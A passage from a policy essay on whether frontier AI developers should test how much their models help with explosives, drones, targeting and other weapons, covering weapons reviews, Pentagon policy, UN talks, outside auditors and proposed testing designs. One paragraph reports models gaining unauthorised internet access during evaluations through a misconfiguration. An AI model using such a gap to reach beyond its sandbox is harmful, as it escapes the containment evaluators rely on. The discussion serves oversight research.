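Finally, lawmakers can exempt military AI on the grounds that other law governs it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* calls public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. This is the best reason for an exemption if the other law covers the same risks.

### Weapons reviews

A weapons review is the closest thing in international law to a test before deployment. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it reviews its weapons under its own policies.

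A reviewer considers whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. For a drone that chooses its own targets, the reviewer would need to know how often it makes errors such as mistaking a bus for a tank. The review could therefore be a demanding test of the drone's software, including any language model in it.

A general-purpose model is not a weapon when the developer releases it, so nobody has to conduct a weapons review then. It might require one once an army builds it into a drone. Targeting-support software is harder to classify because a person still chooses the target and a separate missile does the damage. A lawyer could reasonably classify the software as part of a method of warfare, but a state could also treat it as an office tool and skip the review.

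Even a thorough review would leave out uplift, because being effective does not make a weapon unlawful. A model that lets an army carry out ten times as many lawful strikes could pass easily. The reviewer also considers only the state that will use the weapon, so the result would be the same even if terrorists could use the model to build a bomb.

### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has its own policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a human to approve every target.

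Testers must check that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. For many autonomous weapons, senior officials must also approve the project before formal development and again before the armed forces use the weapon. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

These tests could reveal a lot about a frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. But the directive does not cover cyberweapons, unarmed drones or software that is not part of a weapon system, and weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected usually do not need the senior review. A system like Maven could therefore transform how an army fights without undergoing that review.

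The directive is also an internal policy. The Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress, and an outsider cannot use it to force a developer to publish an assessment.

### The UN talks in Geneva

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to change than a Pentagon directive, but states have been discussing one for more than a decade without starting formal negotiations. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames much of the stalemate on the consensus requirement, which lets a few states block everyone else.

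Progress seemed possible in November 2026. A group of government experts had agreed on elements for a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding. Human Rights Watch and its allies wanted the review conference, held every five years, to give negotiators one year to write a protocol banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to continue the work for two more years. The convention's 128 states parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Existing humanitarian law still applies, so an army that uses an autonomous weapon must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm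 and take feasible precautions.

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover a model that proposes targets to an officer, and it would not require a developer to test how much its chatbot helps someone build a drone.

Before the conference, the UN human rights office came closest to addressing uplift when it warned that autonomous weapons could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states banned them. A ban might reduce the number of finished weapons these groups could buy or steal. It would do less to stop a group that adapts commercial drones with free software, and governments would still need an uplift test to measure how much a frontier model adds to what that group can already do.

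## Whether developers should assess these weapons

Suppose that some of the risks described so far are serious. Frontier developers are not automatically the right people to measure them, because an army or a government laboratory might do it better, and some measurements would change nothing. The case for assessment by developers needs three premises:

1. The model adds materially to the harm, compared with the tools people already have.
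2. Nobody else measures that contribution, or can do so in time.
3. A result would change somebody's decision.

No source seems to set out the case in this form, so the premises and the verdicts on them are my own. If any one of them is close to false, the assessment is worth very little. Take a trial that costs $1.9 million, as the Cambridge one did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 10% chance of finding material uplift and that the developer would act on such a finding half the time. US regulators typically value preventing a death at somewhat over $10 million, so the trial pays for itself if acting would prevent about four deaths:

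10% × 50% × 4 × $10 million = $2 million

If the developer would ignore the result, the trial is worth nothing, however many lives are at stake.

### Who wants a wider scope

Several authors want frontier AI policy to cover more than CBRN weapons and cyberattack, but they disagree about who should do what. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) proposes capability tests in three areas, one of which is "autonomous or semi-autonomous military functions". Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, collects other researchers' calls for frameworks to cover more types of risk and to address current risks as well as future ones. Hersman and Nelson want separate tests for explosives.

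Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that a fixation on hypothetical CBRN weapons has hidden the military uses that already kill civilians, namely intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. They want policymakers to consider removing personal data from training sets and keeping military systems separate from commercial models, but they don't ask developers to test for these military uses. Removing personal data might make a model worse at identifying individuals, but it would do little to stop a model from summarising files an officer gives it, which is a large part of what Claude reportedly does in Maven.

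Simmons-Edler and colleagues also look beyond developers to regulators advised by AI researchers. Nobody appears to have published a full argument that developers should not assess conventional weapons, so I reconstructed most of the objections below.

### How the premises fare for each weapon

| Weapon | Does the model add materially? | Does nobody else measure it? | Would a result change a decision? | Case for developer assessment |
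| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explosives | Doubtful for simple devices, plausible for complex ones | Apparently true, apart from Anthropic's unpublished tests | Yes | Moderate |
| Armed drones | Plausible for directing several at once | True of uplift, though not of flying skill | Sometimes | Moderate |
| Targeting | Probably | Partly false, because the military runs its own tests | Rarely a decision of the developer's | Weak |
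| State weapons research | Unknown | Apparently true in public | Rarely | Weak, except as a warning |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Possibly, and the judgement is getting harder | Partly true | Yes | Strong |
| Other new weapons | Unknown | True | Only general precautions | Weak for specific tests |

For explosives, the third premise is better supported than the first. A developer that forbids questions about bombs still has to decide how cautious its model should be about chemistry and demolition. If a trial found no uplift, the developer could answer more questions from quarry operators and teachers. If it found that the model helped mainly with troubleshooting, the developer would know which conversations to monitor most closely. A trial would therefore be useful even if the developer did not expect to find uplift.

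The second premise is partly in doubt for all the conventional weapons, because a federal task force may be measuring them in secret. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the group, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), in November 2024. It covers "conventional military capabilities" as well as nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, and more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. TRAINS does not appear to have published any results on conventional weapons, so outsiders can't tell whether it has tested for them, though a developer that takes part presumably can.

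The case for developers assessing these weapons is weakest for targeting. The Pentagon already evaluates the models it buys, and it wants them to improve its targeting. A developer can act on a result only before delivery, by changing the model or the contract.

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research "in any domain" was very low. That claim would cover state weapons research, where Anthropic has not tested it directly. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. Anthropic could either test a second field of research or limit the claim to AI research.

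The case for assessment by developers is strongest for new chemical and biological weapons, which they already assess. Developers have access to a model before almost anyone else, and they can add safeguards or delay its release. They have the same early access when the risk is a weapon nobody has described, but they have no specific test to run for it.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that testing effort is scarce and should go to biology. Skilled evaluators and mature methods are scarcer than money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A trial like the one in Cambridge would use about 1% of one company's yearly share. But in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher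 Anka Reuel says people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. I find this a convincing argument against five new full-scale trials, but not against five small checks, with a trial only where a check gives cause for concern.

Tests can also be dangerous. A list of good questions about bombs might leak, and evaluators often run models without safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four cybersecurity evaluations in which a misconfiguration gave Claude models unauthorised access to the open internet. The models lacked the cyber safeguards of released products. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover it until August. A similar mistake in a test with real drones could injure someone. Simulators and harmless tasks avoid most of this danger, and tests that can't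 use them should be run in a government laboratory.

The next objection is that a company has no business judging a state's lawful arms. Even if the developer only measures uplift, the third premise requires someone to act on the result. When the user is a democratic state, I think the legislature or the armed forces should usually do that. The developer still has other decisions to make, such as whether to sell the same ability to a second government or release the model's weights. It could therefore measure targeting uplift without adopting a threshold that would stop it from selling to its own country's military.

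For drones, the hardest objection to answer is that safeguards can't separate civilian from military engineering. If so, filtering questions would fail, but checking customers might work. In 2024, Anthropic described plans to vet partners who needed looser safeguards, based on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their project. A developer could require similar checks for anyone who wants to direct 20 drones at once, but not one. This would inconvenience some farmers and film crews. Assessment results would also be useful without any safeguard, because stadium operators could use them to prepare for what one novice can do with 20 drones.

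An attacker blocked by one model's safeguards could switch to a downloadable model. Khlaaf and colleagues also doubt that keeping weights secret achieves much, because attackers can extract information about a model through ordinary queries. But safeguards can still prevent attacks until an open model catches up. Suppose that an unrestricted frontier model would lead to 12 extra attacks a year, and that safeguards would stop half of them. The safeguards would prevent three attacks if an open model caught up in six months, and one if it caught up in two. The developer of the open model has even more reason to test, since it can't withdraw the model once it is released.

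### Comparing the assessors

| Assessor | Expertise | Secrecy | Independence | Power to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Best on the model, thin on weapons | Needs government help with classified material | Low | High before release |
| Government institute | Good, if it can borrow specialists | High | Independent of the developer, but not of government policy | Low while testing is voluntary |
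| Defence test organisation | Best on weapons and operations | High | Independent of the developer, but part of the customer | Can block a purchase, but not a public release |
| Outside auditor | Mostly alignment and safeguards | Usually no access to classified results | Depends on funding and other business | Can sometimes publish, but cannot block a release |

The developer has the most power but is the least independent, especially if it also sells to the military. It is also hard to predict how it would use that power. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

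Among government bodies, TRAINS has the most suitable membership. Its founding members included the Pentagon, the National Security Agency, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, leads it. But developers take part in federal testing voluntarily. NIST also gives the task force the aim of maintaining American leadership in AI, which could make it reluctant to publish an embarrassing result. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes sections on CAISI and independent verification, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

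Defence test organisations know what an attack involves, but they may know less about language models. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that militaries worldwide worry about their lack of AI expertise, and that current certification procedures were designed for conventional systems. These test organisations could judge well how much a model helps with targeting, but they have little reason to study how much its public version helps a small group.

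On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which gave outside auditors a formal role. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary, one-page document. Each company agrees to monitor its models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks whether the company's controls work. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document does not set a common auditor or test method. The auditor does not have to check whether the company's list of risks is complete, so a company could pass every audit without testing for drones or explosives.

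The first auditors are also specialists in other subjects. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and all the work it describes concerns alignment, monitoring or the analysis of training. At Anthropic, six METR researchers have access similar to that of employees. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, although it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. The biosecurity group SecureBio, the evaluator that knows most about weapons, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish.

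Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish. Accenture is less independent than METR, because Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation work and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

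None of the four is good on every criterion, so I would divide the work among three different designs. Developers would run cheap checks on every major model, independent researchers would run trials on harmless tasks, and a government would test whatever requires secrets or real weapons. The details below are my own proposals unless I name a source.

### A watch-list with light checks

The developer would list every kind of weapon it considered, including those it rejected, with a reason for each decision. There is a precedent in the oil industry, which, according to Collman and colleagues, counts a risk as "known" only once someone has formally documented it, with either a plan to reduce it or explicit sign-off by management. An entry reading "explosives, no test, approved by the chief executive" would at least show who made the decision.

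Each entry would also name an ability that a model would need before it could help much, and a test for that ability that takes days rather than months. Pistillo calls such abilities "precursory capabilities" and wants the Frontier Model Forum to build an early consensus on them and standards bodies to define them for the whole industry. For drones, the test could measure how many simulated aircraft the model can direct at once on a search-and-rescue task. For explosives, it could measure how often the model correctly diagnoses faults in harmless chemistry and electronics. For targeting, it could measure how quickly an analyst using the model finds damaged buildings in photographs taken after an earthquake.

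An improvement of 50% over a fixed baseline would trigger an uplift trial before general release. The fixed baseline guards against risk creep. If each model improved on its predecessor by 15%, the third release would trigger a trial:

1.15³ ≈ 1.52

Below the trigger, the developer would publish the score and repeat the check on the next model.

The checks would miss some dangers, since a model could help with a weapon in ways the chosen ability doesn't capture. They would also cause false alarms, because a model can be better at search and rescue without being useful to an attacker. False alarms are acceptable if the only consequence is a trial.

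### An uplift trial on a harmless task

The best candidate is the drone trial described earlier, in which novices fly unarmed drones in an enclosed hall, because the harmless task closely resembles the dangerous one. Several developers would fund the trial jointly, and an independent group would run it and publish the result whatever it was. One group of participants would have the frontier model, a second would have the best downloadable model, and a third would have only existing free software.

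The researchers would decide beforehand what counts as material uplift. Suppose they chose a success rate 1.25 times that of the group with free software. The action would then depend on where the 95% interval fell:

| Interval for the frontier model's uplift | Action |
| --- | --- |
| Entirely above 1.25 | Check the identity of customers who direct many drones, keep the weights closed, and warn the police and operators of likely targets |
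| Entirely below 1.25 | Add no new safeguards, and repeat the trial when the watch-list triggers it |
| Includes 1.25 | Enlarge the trial, and monitor accounts in the meantime |

The Cambridge trial's wide interval would fall in the last row.

If the downloadable model helped about as much as the frontier model, identity checks would achieve little. The main response would then be to warn the people who defend likely targets. The developer of the downloadable model would also need to see the result before releasing its next version.

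If 50% of participants succeeded with free software and 75% with the frontier model, the trial would need about 160 people in each group to put the whole confidence interval for the ratio of success rates above 1.25. Three groups would require 480 people, which would cost about $6 million at the Cambridge trial's cost per participant. Two days with drones should cost much less per person than eight weeks in a laboratory, but the trial would still be too expensive to repeat for every model, so the watch-list comes first.

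### A classified test with a public summary

The third design would cover nuclear weapons, the weapon-specific steps in a drone attack, and targeting with real military data. CAISI could run it through TRAINS, and the Energy Department's laboratories and the Pentagon would supply specialists. The developer would hand over a version of the model without safeguards at least 30 days before release. To limit the military's influence as a buyer, people who decide on military purchases would not choose the questions or grade the answers.

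The public summary would give one of four grades for each weapon and type of user: no material uplift over public tools, some uplift, substantial uplift, or not tested. It would also state the model version, the number of testers and the days they spent, but not the test questions or answers. If the grade for a small group of attackers were "some uplift", the developer would have to build a classifier from indicators supplied by the government, as Anthropic did for nuclear weapons. A grade of "substantial uplift" would require the developer to delay the public release until the testers confirmed that its safeguards worked. As long as federal testing remains voluntary, the developer would have to agree to these conditions by contract in advance.

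Targeting needs a different response because the armed forces want the uplift. The developer would have no veto, but if a model let a targeting cell propose five times as many targets, the military would have to show the legislature that it could check five times as many or limit the pace of its strikes.

There is some demand for this kind of openness. On 9 September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the framework for reviewing frontier models. The letter was about the rules, not the results, and a government that keeps its rules secret may be even less willing to publish grades. It might also inflate a favoured company's grade, which outsiders could not check. A fixed publication date would make it harder to withhold a bad result, and the "not tested" grade would show which weapons the government left out without revealing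 anything about how to build them.
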